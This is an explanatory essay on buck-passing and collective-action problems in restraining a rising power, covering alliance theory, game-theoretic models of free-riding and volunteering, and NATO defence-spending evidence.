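# Buck-passing and the collective-action problem of restraining a rising power

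## What buck-passing is and how it differs from other responses to a rising power

Buck-passing is the practice of leaving another state to bear the burden of stopping a threat to both. The expression reportedly comes from poker, where a player who did not want to deal passed a marker, the buck, to the next player. Scholars use the idea mainly to explain why coalitions against dangerous states form late or never form. The same reasoning applies equally to a group of companies or governments watching one AI developer pull ahead of the rest.

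Suppose three states, A, B and C, all border a fourth, R. R's economy and army are growing much faster than theirs, and within ten years R will be able to dictate terms to all three. If that happens, each of them loses something worth 50. Any one of them could prevent it now with a military build-up that costs 30. If A were R's only neighbour, it would spend the 30 to save the 50. But if B pays for the build-up, A keeps its 50 and spends nothing, and B and C can reason the same way. So R may go unchecked even though all three states want to stop it and can afford to.

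Economists call a benefit like the stopping of R a public good, meaning that it reaches everyone whether or not they helped to pay for it. A lighthouse is the usual example, because its keeper cannot light the channel only for the ships that paid. Free-riding means enjoying a public good while leaving its cost to someone else, and buck-passing is free-riding on the restraint of a dangerous power. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder 1990), an article about alliances before the two world wars, gives two motives for it. A state may want to avoid an unnecessary cost. It may also expect to gain from staying out, as A would if a war between B and R weakened them both and left A relatively stronger. The numbers above include only the money saved, so they probably understate the temptation to pass the buck.

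### The other things a threatened state can do

R is a rising power, an actor whose strength is growing fast enough relative to others to threaten them later. R need not have any hostile plan yet. A, B and C are the threatened actors, who would lose if R got its way. Buck-passing is one of several ways they can respond.

| Response | What A does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing by arming | Builds up its own strength against a threat that R has not yet carried out | A doubles its tank force |
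| Balancing by allying | Joins others against that threat | A settles an old border quarrel with B and signs a defence pact |
| Buck-passing | Leaves B or C to bear the cost of stopping R | A freezes its military budget because B is mobilising |
| Delay | Puts off its own action in the hope of acting on better terms later | A orders aircraft and avoids any quarrel with R until they arrive |
| Bandwagoning | Sides with R, for safety or for a share of the gains | A signs a treaty with R and takes a slice of C |
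| Hiding | Recognises the threat and deliberately does nothing about it | A declares itself neutral and stops criticising R |
| Preventive action | Acts against R now because acting later would be harder or impossible | A bombs R's new arms plants before they open |

The definitions of balancing, bandwagoning and hiding come from *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security* (2017), by the political scientists Savic and Shirkey. Savic and Shirkey count fighting back after an invasion as defence, not balancing. Belgium and the Netherlands entered the Second World War because Germany had invaded them, so they were defending themselves. Britain and France were balancing, since they went to war over a threat that had not yet reached their own soil. A balancer does not have to join the weaker side. The United States was stronger than the Soviet Union when it helped to found NATO, and most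 scholars still call NATO an act of balancing.

Hiding and buck-passing can look identical from outside, since A does nothing in both cases, but A's expectations differ. A buck-passer thinks somebody has to stop R and expects B to do it. A state that hides may think nobody will stop R, and hopes that R will leave it alone or turn elsewhere. Balancing and preventive action also overlap. Savic and Shirkey describe a balancer as trying first to deter and, if that fails, gathering enough strength to win a defensive or a preventive war.

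### A hard case

On March 7, 1936, German troops entered the Rhineland, the strip of western Germany that the Treaty of Versailles had barred them from, and France did not fight. The French foreign minister, Flandin, told the British prime minister that the moment had come for Britain to take the lead against Germany. Flandin may have been passing the buck, but a government too weak to act alone would have made the same request, and one that wanted to gain time might have as well.

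One way to separate these motives is to ask what would have changed the government's mind. If Britain had suddenly become stronger and promised to march, a buck-passing France would have done less because it could rely on Britain, whereas a weak France would have done more because it now had a chance of winning. If France had learned that time favoured Germany, it would have acted at once if it was merely delaying, but kept waiting for Britain if it was buck-passing.

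By this test, France in 1936 seems to have been mostly weak, or at least convinced that it was, though it was also delaying a good deal. Savic and Shirkey conclude that France would have been more likely to fight if it could have counted on robust British support, whereas a buck-passer would have been less likely to. General Gamelin, the head of the French general staff, expected a war over the Rhineland to begin in deadlock and eventually end in French defeat. France and Britain were also rearming, and hoped to face Germany on better terms in 1940 than in 1936 or 1938. Savic and Shirkey call this passing the buck to the future, but the phrase obscures an important difference, because a state that delays still intends to confront the threat itself.

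The verdict is less certain than it sounds. The French command badly overestimated German strength, and each government tended to compare its own forces with Germany's without counting its partner's. Savic and Shirkey acknowledge that this may have come from honest doubt about the partner or from leaders looking for reasons to do nothing. If the second explanation is right, some of the weakness was an excuse for buck-passing. Records of what ministers told each other cannot fully settle the question, because ministers had good reason to plead weakness.

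### Why nobody can simply strike a deal with R

All of these responses are expensive or risky, and R does not want a hostile coalition on its borders either, so an agreement ought to suit everyone. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the general puzzle with a simple example. If one state has an 80% chance of beating another, both do better by dividing the stakes roughly in proportion to their strength than by going to war.

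The balance of power is about to shift toward R. Suppose that only A and R are involved, and that they dispute a province worth 100 to each. Each would lose 10 by fighting a war, whoever won, and the winner would keep the province for good. R would have a 40% chance of winning today and an 80% chance in ten years.

| | Today | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| R's chance of winning | 40% | 80% |
| What R can expect from war | 40 − 10 = 30 | 80 − 10 = 70 |
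| What A can expect from war | 60 − 10 = 50 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Divisions that both prefer to war | R gets 30 to 50 | R gets 70 to 90 |

Suppose A and R agree today that R gets 45 and A gets 55, permanently. Both prefer this to fighting now. But in ten years R can expect 70 from a war, so it will not settle for 45, and the most A can then keep without fighting is 30. A can expect 50 if it fights today. So A does better to fight now, unless the income from the province in the meantime counts for a lot, even though a division exists that would leave both better off.

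This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot bind itself not to exploit its greater strength later. In this example, the shift in strength moves 40 units' worth of the province from A to R, while a war destroys 20 units in all. When the shift moves more than a war would destroy, no promise from R can keep A from preferring to act now unless someone enforces it. With a shift from 40% to 50%, only 10 units would move, and a deal could hold.

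Even if R is sincere, its promises are not credible. Savic and Shirkey point out that peaceful and aggressive rising powers have the same reason to claim good intentions, and that a sincere government may change its mind or lose office. They argue that Southeast Asian states would have little reason to balance against China if it could irrevocably renounce its claims in the South China Sea, but that it is hard to see how China could do so.

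Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism in preventive war, in pre-emptive attacks (strikes that a state launches because going first carries an advantage), and in bargaining over things that alter future strength, such as Czechoslovakia at the Munich conference of 1938. In that kind of bargaining, whatever A concedes to keep the peace makes R stronger in the next round. The LessWrong essay applies the argument to a race for artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and claims that commitment problems add to a significant risk of war before one state achieves it.

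The pressure to act early falls on the threatened side. Monteiro and Debs (2018) observe in *An Economic Theory of War* that in the standard bargaining models, a rising state wants peace because peace lets its relative strength keep growing. They think this prediction misses important cases, such as Germany and Japan, which they describe as weak, rising states that went to war anyway.

Savic and Shirkey model the choice facing a threatened actor, A, when another actor, R, considers a move such as seizing a strategic territory. The move costs R *c*<sub>R</sub>, is worth *v* to R in itself, and shifts the balance of strength between the two by *r* in R's favor. If A lets the move pass, R nets *v* + *r* − *c*<sub>R</sub> and A loses *r*. If A balances, it cancels the shift at a cost of *c*<sub>A</sub>, and R nets only *v* − *c*<sub>R</sub>. A should therefore balance when *r* is at least as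 large as *c*<sub>A</sub>, and otherwise let the move pass.

*r* depends on how aggressive A believes R to be, how close the two are in strength, and how useful the gain would be in an attack. Luxembourg could spend most of its income on its army without alarming anyone. France and the Soviet Union were both largely trying to protect themselves from another invasion when France built the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts, and the Soviet Union set up satellite states in Eastern Europe after 1945. The satellites worried neighbouring countries far more, because Soviet armies could have used them as a base for attacking Western Europe, whereas the French forts were fixed in place.

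The model also implies, counterintuitively, that threatening to balance works best against a rising power that wants strength for its own sake, because balancing takes away the strength it seeks. A state that wants the territory itself will take it despite the opposition if *v* alone covers the cost.

Savic and Shirkey conclude that commitment problems lie behind all balancing, since A would have nothing to fear from *r* if R could bind itself never to use it. Kenneth Waltz, the American theorist of international politics, held instead that states balance against power as such. Savic and Shirkey reply that this amounts to the same thing, because an actor whose future intentions nobody can know cannot commit. The reply is fair, but almost no state can bind its successors, so almost every imbalance of power contains a commitment problem, and the claim explains less than it seems to. Powell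 warns that "commitment problem" can become a catch-all label unless a few general mechanisms account for many cases. Comparing *r* with *c*<sub>A</sub> gives the argument some explanatory power, because it identifies imbalances that A can sensibly ignore.

The comparison settles what A will do only if A is the sole threatened actor. When R's gain in strength also hurts B and C, each of the three can hope that another will make the effort to offset it.

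### Waltz's two failures

The idea that the number of powers matters in this way comes from Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz argued that states without a common government tend to balance against threats, but that they do so badly when there are several great powers, and can fail in two opposite ways.

Buck-passing means leaving other states to oppose an aggressor. Each additional power makes it harder to know who threatens whom and who will oppose whom, and gives every state another state to leave the job to. The balancing coalition then forms too late, and the aggressor can defeat its opponents one at a time. Waltz's example was Europe before the Second World War, when some British and French leaders could hope that Germany and Russia would hold each other in check or fight to exhaustion.

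Chain-ganging is the opposite failure, in which an ally drags a state into war and a threat meets far too much opposition rather than too little. Allies of roughly equal strength depend on each other so heavily that neither can survive the other's defeat. A state therefore cannot credibly threaten to sit out a reckless ally's war. In Waltz's example from 1914, Germany had to follow if Austria-Hungary marched, because Austria-Hungary's collapse would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe.

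Christensen and Snyder object that a government cannot use a theory that allows for both errors to determine which one to fear. They add a factor, whether governments believe attackers or defenders have the advantage.

Waltz also argued that neither failure can arise between two superpowers. A superpower does not need its small allies to survive, so it has no reason to follow one of them into a disastrous war. It cannot pass the buck either, because no smaller state could face the rival superpower alone. Waltz did see a danger that superpowers would overreact to minor threats on the periphery because nobody else could deal with them. Christensen and Snyder answer that the stakes there are small by definition, so a superpower following its own interest should keep its interventions limited. They concede that Cold War governments sometimes did otherwise, and they blame misperception and domestic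 politics. They judge a two-power world to be "an ameliorator rather than a panacea".

The claim applies only to the two superpowers, and their allies can still free-ride on them. It holds only as long as no third state is strong enough to stop either superpower.

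## Restraint as a public good and who pays for it

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson argued that people who share a goal will often fail to contribute to it. If a group is large and each member receives little of the benefit, no member gains by providing any of it alone, which is why states levy taxes and trade unions demand compulsory membership. A small group can do better because one member's share of the benefit may be large enough to justify contributing. But the group usually ends up with less of the shared good than its members would choose together, and the members with the most at stake contribute more than their share.

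In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) applied Olson's argument to alliances, asking why the United States spent a larger share of its income on defence than European allies who lived much nearer the Soviet army and were less able to defend themselves. They thought national interest was enough to explain the difference, which some observers had credited to American moral superiority.

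### Why the state with the most at stake pays

Suppose A, B and C can each spend resources on holding R back. Write *g*<sub>i</sub> for what state i spends, and *G* for the three efforts added together. The payoff to state i is

*U*<sub>i</sub> = *w*<sub>i</sub> ln(*G*) − *g*<sub>i</sub>

where *w*<sub>i</sub> measures how much state i has at stake. The logarithm makes each extra unit of effort less useful than the last, so that raising the total from 5 to 10 helps exactly as much as raising it from 1 to 2. Let A's stake be 6, B's 3 and C's 1.

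An extra unit of effort is worth *w*<sub>i</sub>/*G* to state i, which gives up 1 to supply it. A therefore wants the total to reach 6, B wants 3 and C wants 1. Once A has supplied 6, another unit is worth only half a unit to B and a sixth of a unit to C, so neither contributes. No other division is stable, because A gains by adding more at any total below 6, and B and C gain by withdrawing whatever they have put in at a total of 6.

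Together the three states value an extra unit of effort at 10/*G*, so they would gain from adding effort until the total reached 10, but acting separately they stop at 6.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Spending when each decides alone | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Payoff | 4.75 | 5.38 | 1.79 | 11.92 |
| Spending in proportion to stakes | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Payoff | 7.82 | 3.91 | 1.30 | 13.03 |

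When each state decides alone, B ends up better off than A, although A has twice as much at stake. Olson and Zeckhauser's remedy is to split the cost of every extra unit in the same proportions as the benefit. If A pays 60% of each unit, B 30% and C 10%, all three want a total of 10. But B and C would lose by signing such an agreement, because they already get 6 units without paying. B would pay at most 1.53 to raise the total from 6 to 10, and C at most 0.51. To leave nobody worse off, A would therefore have to pay for at least about 8 of the 10 units, although it gets only 60% of the benefit.

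A might threaten to supply nothing. If B believed the threat, B would supply 3 and A would end up with 6.59 instead of 4.75. But B has no reason to believe it, because once B had supplied 3, A would gain by adding another 3. Olson and Zeckhauser similarly argue that an American threat to cut defence spending to nothing would carry little weight, since the Soviet Union could end American independence before the savings were of any use.

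Total effort in this model equals the largest single stake. If ten states had a stake of 1 each, the joint optimum would still be 10, but total effort would be 1. This quantifies Waltz's worry that more powers mean more states to leave the job to. Total effort falls because the stakes are divided among more states. Adding a fourth state with a stake of 2 would leave total effort at 6, though it would raise the joint optimum.

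### How far the result depends on the formula

In the model, state A would pay for all of the restraint even if its stake were 3.1 and state B's were 3. That result is not believable. It depends on the assumption that every unit of effort costs the same, however much a state has already spent.

Olson and Zeckhauser imagine two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that are identical except that Big Atlantis is twice the size. Suppose Big Atlantis also spends twice as much on defence. An extra unit of defence is still worth twice as much to Big Atlantis and costs both countries the same, so either Big Atlantis will want to add more or Little Atlantis will want to cut. Without income effects, this leads to the same extreme, in which the larger country bears the whole burden. Income effects, in which past sacrifices make a state less willing to make further ones, soften that result.

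Rising costs also matter. A country's first soldiers are volunteers who cost little, but its last are skilled workers it must conscript from factories. The table keeps the stakes at 6, 3 and 1 and changes only the cost of effort.

| Cost to state i of effort *g*<sub>i</sub> | A spends | B spends | C spends | Total | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: *g*<sub>i</sub> | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
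| Rising, same for all: *g*<sub>i</sub>²/2 | 1.90 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 3.16 | 5.48 |
| Rising, more slowly for states with larger stakes: *g*<sub>i</sub>²/(2*w*<sub>i</sub>) | 5.31 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 6.78 | 10 |

If extra effort gets harder at the same rate for all three states, they contribute in exact proportion to their stakes, and A is no longer exploited. If A, which has the most at stake, is also the biggest state and so finds extra effort easier, its share of the burden rises back to 78%. The total contribution falls short of the joint optimum under every assumption here, so the shortfall is a much safer prediction than the claim that large members bear a disproportionate share of the burden.

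Olson and Zeckhauser allow one exception to the unequal burden. In an all-out war, a state may value defence so highly that help from an ally does not tempt it to spend less. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American strength on its side was growing rapidly. Even in such a war, they argue, the allies together supply less defence than they would jointly choose.

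### Strikes, embargoes and coalitions

So far the efforts of A, B and C have added up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions to a public good can combine in other ways. Only the largest single contribution counts for a best-shot good, and only the smallest counts for a weakest-link good. A threshold good is provided only if total contributions reach a minimum.

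| Instrument | How contributions combine | Outcome with stakes of 6, 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint arms build-up | Sum | A spends 6, B and C nothing |
| Single strike on R's arms plants | Best shot | A spends 6 or B spends 3, the others nothing |
| Embargo on something R could buy from any one of them | Weakest link | Each gives up at most 1 |
| Coalition that needs a minimum strength to fight | Threshold | Depends on the minimum |

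Two weak raids on a well-protected plant do not add up to one strong raid, so a strike is close to a best-shot good. Either A strikes alone or B does, and both outcomes are stable. If B is going to strike with an effort of 3, A prefers to leave it to B, because A gets 6.59 from B's weaker strike and only 4.75 from launching a stronger one itself. If A is going to strike, B does nothing. Each would rather the other struck, so each has a reason to wait.

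An embargo works the other way round. If R can buy all the machine tools it needs from any one of the three, the embargo is only as tight as the loosest participant's controls. C has the least at stake, so its controls are likely to be the loosest. A and B cannot make up for this by tightening their own controls, and they would have to compensate C for tightening its. There is little room to free-ride in the ordinary sense, because a state that relaxes its own controls gets a looser embargo too. In practice the temptation to sell is probably stronger than this suggests, since R will pay the last willing seller a very good price.

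These labels depend on circumstances. If each supplier can make only a few machines a year, each supplier that withdraws hurts R a little, and the embargo's effect is the sum of these losses. If only one state supplies the machines, it can impose the embargo alone. In an arms build-up, the total matters when R must face its opponents' combined forces, but if R can choose where to attack, the worst-defended stretch of frontier may matter most.

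In the threshold case, suppose that stopping R takes a total effort of 8, that any smaller effort is wasted, and that success is worth 6 to A, 3 to B and 1 to C. No state will provide 8 alone. If each expects the others to do nothing, none will act, even though success would be worth 10 to the three together. But if A contributes 5.5 and B contributes 2.5, neither can cut its contribution without making the effort fail. A and B are then the minimal coalition, the smallest group of threatened actors strong enough to stop the rising power, and C rides free. The difficulty for A and B is more a lack of trust than a temptation to free-ride, since each is willing to contribute if it is sure the other will.

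Olson and Zeckhauser note in a footnote that a small country might spend nothing on defence on its own, because it could never win, but spend more inside an alliance where its troops might tip the balance. They doubt that this happens often, because even a small force can make an attack not worth launching.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) ran experiments in which players moved in sequence. As the theory predicts, free-riding was lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot goods. This supports the distinction, though players who can see each other's moves have an easier problem than governments that must guess each other's intentions.

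### What NATO's budgets show

Alliance budgets offer the longest record for testing these ideas on states. Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 NATO members by their gross national product in 1964 and by the share of it they spent on defence. The United States came first on both lists, spending 9.0%, and Luxembourg came last on both, spending 1.7%. The rank correlation was .490 (1 means the lists have the same order, 0 that they are unrelated), which is significant at the usual 5% level. A different set of figures for 1960 gave .635, and differences in income per head did not account for the result.

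With 14 countries, though, a single country can change the correlation a lot. Portugal had the second-smallest economy and the second-highest defence share, 7.7%, while it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Leaving out Portugal raises the 1964 correlation to .73, while leaving out the United States lowers it to .36, which is too low to be significant.

A cleverer test used NATO's shared pipelines and supply depots. Members split the cost by negotiated percentages, so a small ally could not leave a larger one to pay for each extra unit. Here the pattern reversed, and smaller members devoted a larger share of their income to the shared facilities than larger ones, with a correlation of −.538. This is decent evidence for the theory, which predicts a much more even burden when members share the cost of each extra unit. Olson and Zeckhauser admit a rival explanation, because the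 facilities were in continental Europe, brought in foreign currency and eventually became the property of the host countries.

According to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), the United States pays about 14.9% of NATO's common funds, to which members contribute by formula. But it accounts for well over half of the alliance's total military spending.

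The link between size and burden soon weakened. *Free-riding in alliances* (Plümper and Neumayer 2015) reviews the later tests. Todd Sandler and John Forbes put the correlation at .319 in 1960 and only .099 in 1975, and found no significant link after 1967. Their figure for 1960 is about half of Olson and Zeckhauser's for the same year, so the choice of data matters a good deal. John Oneal and Paul Diehl controlled for several other influences over 1950 to 1986 and still found an effect of size, but it dropped from 0.21 to 0.05 after 1967.

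Sandler and Forbes blamed NATO's 1967 change in strategy from relying on the threat of all-out nuclear retaliation to "flexible response", which required forces that could fight at the front. A nuclear deterrent can protect Denmark as well as it protects Ohio, whereas a tank brigade in Bavaria mostly protects Bavaria. Sandler and Keith Hartley later generalised the point, arguing that the more of a force's benefit an ally can keep for itself, the more it has to pay for its own defence, whatever its size.

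Plümper and Neumayer argue that spending levels cannot prove free-riding. The United States, which had troops in 150 countries and about four-fifths of the world's aircraft carriers, would spend a larger share of its income on defense than Denmark even if NATO did not exist.

They looked instead at changes in spending by 12 allies from 1956 to 1988. For each ally they estimated one response to growth in American military spending and another to growth in Soviet spending in years when Soviet spending grew faster than American spending. A response of 1 means that the ally increased its own spending by the same percentage. They counted an ally as a free-rider if its two responses added up to less than 1.

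Of the twelve countries, only Portugal reached the threshold, with responses that add up to 1.12. West Germany's add up to about 0.63, Norway's to 0.51 and Britain's to −0.36. Plümper and Neumayer treat Portugal as an outlier because it was a dictatorship for most of the period. They call the German case inconclusive because West Germany also reached the threshold in one of several checks.

The size of an ally's economy had no statistically significant correlation with how much it free-rode (0.10), but its location did matter. Excluding Portugal, allies free-rode less if they bordered a Warsaw Pact country or lay within 150 miles of one by sea, and more the further their capitals were from Moscow.

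The method has weaknesses, some of which Plümper and Neumayer point out. An ally that started with a tiny army and then matched American growth every year would pass the test, though it had contributed very little. The benchmark also does not distinguish an ally that relies on Washington from one that ignores both superpowers and sets its budget by domestic politics. If allies free-ride deliberately, as in the model, they should cut spending when American spending rises. The estimates are negative for eight of the twelve allies, but clearly so for only four: the Netherlands, Belgium, France and Turkey. Simple reliance on the United States therefore explains some allies' spending better than others'.

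### Spending since The Hague

At their 2025 summit in The Hague, NATO governments promised to spend 5% of GDP on defence and security by 2035, including 3.5% of GDP on core military needs. Spain negotiated an exemption. The previous promise, made in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea, was 2%. CSIS counts 3 of 27 members meeting it in 2014 and 7 of 29 in 2022. NATO (2026) announced in March that every ally had reached 2% in 2025.

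That was slightly premature. ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026), a review by an Estonian research centre, reports revised figures that put Czechia, Slovenia and Albania below 2% in 2025. For 2026 it gives these estimates:

| | Core defence spending, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| Lithuania | 5.33 |
| Estonia | 5.11 |
| Latvia | 4.92 |
| Poland | 4.68 |
| Greece | 3.65 |
| Slovenia (lowest) | 1.61 |

The United States spends about 3.2% of GDP on defence, down from 3.71% in 2014, according to The National's *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence* (2026). Ten allies spend only slightly more than 2%.

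Four of the five heaviest spenders relative to income border Russia, and the top three are small. Olson and Zeckhauser expected large members to carry the heaviest burden by this measure, and in 1964 most of them did. Their model can account for the change if *w* measures a state's fear of the enemy as well as its wealth, and they note that a country on the enemy's border may value defence more. But Estonia's economy is so small that even a very frightened Estonia has a much smaller absolute stake than the United States, so the simple model predicts that it would spend nothing. Estonia must be buying something for itself that American spending does not provide.

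The overall increase in spending is also hard to reconcile with steady free-riding. CSIS reports that the European members and Canada raised their spending by 54% in real terms between 2022 and 2025, after a 33% increase over the previous eight years. ICDS expects them to provide 42.7% of NATO's spending in 2026, up from 30.3% in 2021.

There are two good explanations. One is fear of Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which fits Olson and Zeckhauser's exception for times of extreme insecurity. The other is doubt about American protection. In June 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that his country's "annual NATO dues" would depend on whether other members met their targets. Free-riding is riskier when the largest contributor might withdraw the shared good. Both pressures have grown together, so it is impossible to tell from NATO's totals how much each contributed.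 The contrast among allies points to fear of Russia, since the threat of American withdrawal applies to both Spain and Estonia, though Estonia would lose more if it were carried out.

### When defence also buys private benefits

An army that helps to restrain R can also put down a rebellion, guard a disputed border or impress a neighbour. Olson and Zeckhauser concede this and conclude, oddly, that allies who distrust one another may do better as a group, because their quarrels with one another give them reasons to keep larger forces.

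The earlier model shows why this makes budgets hard to interpret. Suppose B and C each keep a force of 2 for reasons of their own, and these forces also help restrain R. A wants a total of 6, so it adds only 2. The three budgets are now equal, so the burden looks fairly shared. But B and C have spent nothing for the sake of restraining R, and the total is still 4 short of what the group would choose. Comparing budgets can therefore miss free-riding, as it does here, or, when budgets are unequal, suggest free-riding where there is none.

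Lanoszka, in *Do Allies Really Free Ride*, complains that people who use the term "free-riding" rarely define it. In the everyday sense, a free-rider contributes nothing. Among NATO members, that describes Iceland, which has no armed forces, and hardly any others.

The claim that small allies exploit large ones is poorly supported. The correlation behind it depends on which countries are included, faded within a decade or so, and has an obvious alternative explanation, America's worldwide commitments. The weaker claim, that allies respond less than fully to a shared threat, has better support, because Plümper and Neumayer's test removes much of the effect of those commitments. The shortfall in the allies' total effort matters most for restraining a rising power, but budget shares cannot test for it directly. The best evidence for it is that NATO members have repeatedly missed their own targets,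 which were numbers of divisions in the 1960s and percentages of GDP after 2014. A government may, however, agree to a target mainly because it hopes the others will meet it.

Whether benefits are private should also affect how much allies free-ride. *The likelihood of local allies free-riding* (Elias, 2017) examines 144 American requests to local allies in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. The allies free-rode in 45% of cases, and their decision to do so depended on whether the United States could exclude them from the benefit.

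A large ally can, at least in principle, withdraw a treaty guarantee, but nobody can withhold the benefit of a weaker R, even from a state that publicly condemned the attack on R's arms plants. A trench on C's own border protects C first. States facing a rising power should therefore be much more willing to pay for their own fortifications than for action to stop that power from becoming a threat.

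## Waiting for someone else to act first

In the spending models, each state chooses how much to contribute, but a state can only raid R's arms plants or leave the raid to a neighbour. The sociologist Diekmann (1985) reduced this kind of choice to a small game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*.

In a volunteer's dilemma, *n* players decide at the same moment whether to act. Each player who acts bears a cost *c*. If at least one player acts, all *n* receive a benefit *b*, which is larger than *c*. If nobody acts, nobody receives anything.

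| | Somebody else acts | Nobody else acts |
|---|---|---|
| Act | *b* − *c* | *b* − *c* |
| Do nothing | *b* | 0 |

Acting is better than doing nothing if nobody else acts, but worse if somebody else does. Diekmann notes that in other social traps, by contrast, refusing to contribute is the best choice whatever the others do.

There are *n* stable outcomes in which one player acts and the rest do not. These are stable because the volunteer would lose by withdrawing and the others would lose by joining in. But each player prefers that somebody else volunteer, and identical players who cannot communicate have no way to settle on who it will be. If they all use the same strategy, the outcome is stable only if each acts with some probability between 0 and 1.

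### How often nobody acts

Let *q* be the probability that a player does nothing. Acting brings *b* − *c* for certain. Doing nothing brings *b* unless all the other *n* − 1 players also do nothing, which happens with probability *q*<sup>n−1</sup>. A player leaves the choice to chance only if both options are worth the same, so

*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*<sup>n−1</sup>)

and therefore *q* = (*c*/*b*)<sup>1/(n−1)</sup>. The probability that nobody at all acts is *q*<sup>n</sup>, or (*c*/*b*)<sup>n/(n−1)</sup>. The table shows what happens when acting costs a quarter of the benefit.

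| Players | Each does nothing | Nobody acts | Average number who act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 6% | 1.50 |
| 3 | 50% | 13% | 1.50 |
| 5 | 71% | 18% | 1.46 |
| 10 | 86% | 21% | 1.43 |
| Very many | close to 100% | close to 25% | 1.39 |

Each player is less likely to act in a larger group. Less obviously, the whole group is also more likely to fail, even though it has more potential volunteers. A player is indifferent between acting and waiting only if the chance that all the others do nothing is exactly *c*/*b*, whatever the size of the group. The group fails when all the others do nothing and this player does nothing too, and this player is more likely to do nothing in a larger group.

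In this report's opening example, stopping R cost 30 and saved each neighbour 50. Two neighbours who behaved this way would fail to stop R 36% of the time, and three would fail 46% of the time.

The players also gain nothing from the chance to free-ride, since each expects *b* − *c*, the same as if it acted for certain. Sometimes nobody acts, and sometimes two or three players bear the cost when one would have been enough. Bergstrom's *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (2012) shows that total failure still becomes more likely in larger groups when only one of the volunteers has to do the job. Sharing the cost can help. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), the cost falls exponentially with the number of volunteers, and a larger group may be more likely to succeed if the cost is low enough.

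### Waiting costs and closing windows

Governments can usually put off a decision and watch what the others do. Suppose R's growing strength harms each neighbour by *d* a year until one of them stops it, which any neighbour can do at any time at a loss of *c*. Economists call this a war of attrition, a contest in which waiting harms everyone and the first to give in, here by stopping R, bears the loss.

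Suppose each state acts at a rate λ, so that it acts within a short time Δ with probability λΔ. If state A waits for that time, it loses *d*Δ. If the cost of acting is rising at *c*′ a year, waiting also adds *c*′Δ to what A will pay if it has to act after all. But one of the other *n* − 1 states may act first, with probability (*n* − 1)λΔ, and save A the whole of *c*. A is willing either to act or to wait when

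(*n* − 1)λ*c* = *d* + *c*′

which gives λ = (*d* + *c*′)/((*n* − 1)*c*).

Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, derives the equivalent rule for a game with separate periods. In each period the players face a new volunteer's dilemma, where the benefit of someone acting now is the cost of acting plus the loss from waiting one more period. As the periods get shorter, his rule approaches the rate above.

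When the cost of acting is constant, the average delay is (*n* − 1)*c*/(*nd*). The table uses *c* = 30 and *d* = 3 a year.

| States | Average delay | Average loss from waiting, per state | Average cost of acting, per state | Total per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 years | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 3 | 6.7 years | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 5 | 8 years | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| 10 | 9 years | 27 | 3 | 30 |

A state that acted on the first day would also lose 30, so each state does as badly, on average, as if it had acted at once. Ten states together lose an average of 300, although any one of them could have solved the problem by losing 30. The average delay grows with the number of states but never exceeds *c*/*d*, which is ten years here.

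If the cost of stopping R starts at 30 and rises by 3 a year because R is fortifying its plants, the average delay with three states drops from 6.7 years to 5. A state that waits now faces a higher cost if it ends up acting itself, as well as putting up with R for longer, so it will wait only if the others are more likely to step in soon. The same is true of all three, so all three must act faster. They are no better off, because each still expects to lose 30.

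A closing window speeds action only while acting is still worthwhile. In Campos-Mercade's game, which has a last period, players stop volunteering once the remaining loss is smaller than the cost of preventing it. If R's plants will soon be impregnable, the states may hurry to act beforehand, but any state that has not acted by then will give up. If the cost of acting is falling instead, *c*′ is negative and everyone acts more slowly. Nobody acts while the cost falls faster than *d*.

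### When states differ

The probabilities in these models make more sense as one state's uncertainty about another, whose generals and budget it cannot see, than as governments choosing at random whether to go to war. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984) built this uncertainty into the waiting game in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*. Everyone values the public good equally, but each player knows only its own cost of providing it. Players with higher costs wait longer, so the player with the lowest cost eventually acts, as Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994) summarise the result in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*.

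To see how long that takes, suppose three states each lose 3 a year to R, and each state's cost of stopping R is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 60. A state's best waiting time then depends on its own cost:

| Cost of acting | Waits |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 years |
| 20 | 2.9 years |
| 30 | 7.7 years |
| 40 | 17.3 years |

The states learn from each other's inaction. If nobody has acted after three years, each can conclude that the other two would find the job burdensome, and that it may have to wait much longer than it had hoped. The outcome is clearly better in one way than in the game with identical players, because the state that would find the job least burdensome ends up doing it.

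Private information also changes how the number of states affects delay. The average delay in this example is 3.3 years with either two or three states, 2.7 with five and 1.6 with ten. Each state waits longer in a larger group, but a larger group is also more likely to include a state that can stop R at almost no cost. This depends on such a state being possible. If no state's cost could be below 15, the average delay would tend to 5 years as the number of states grew.

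Li (2026), in *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values*, finds a similar result for large groups of players who have the same cost but value the good differently. The share of the good's value lost to waiting tends toward the cost divided by the highest value any player could have. The delay in a large group therefore depends on how much the players think any one member could value the good.

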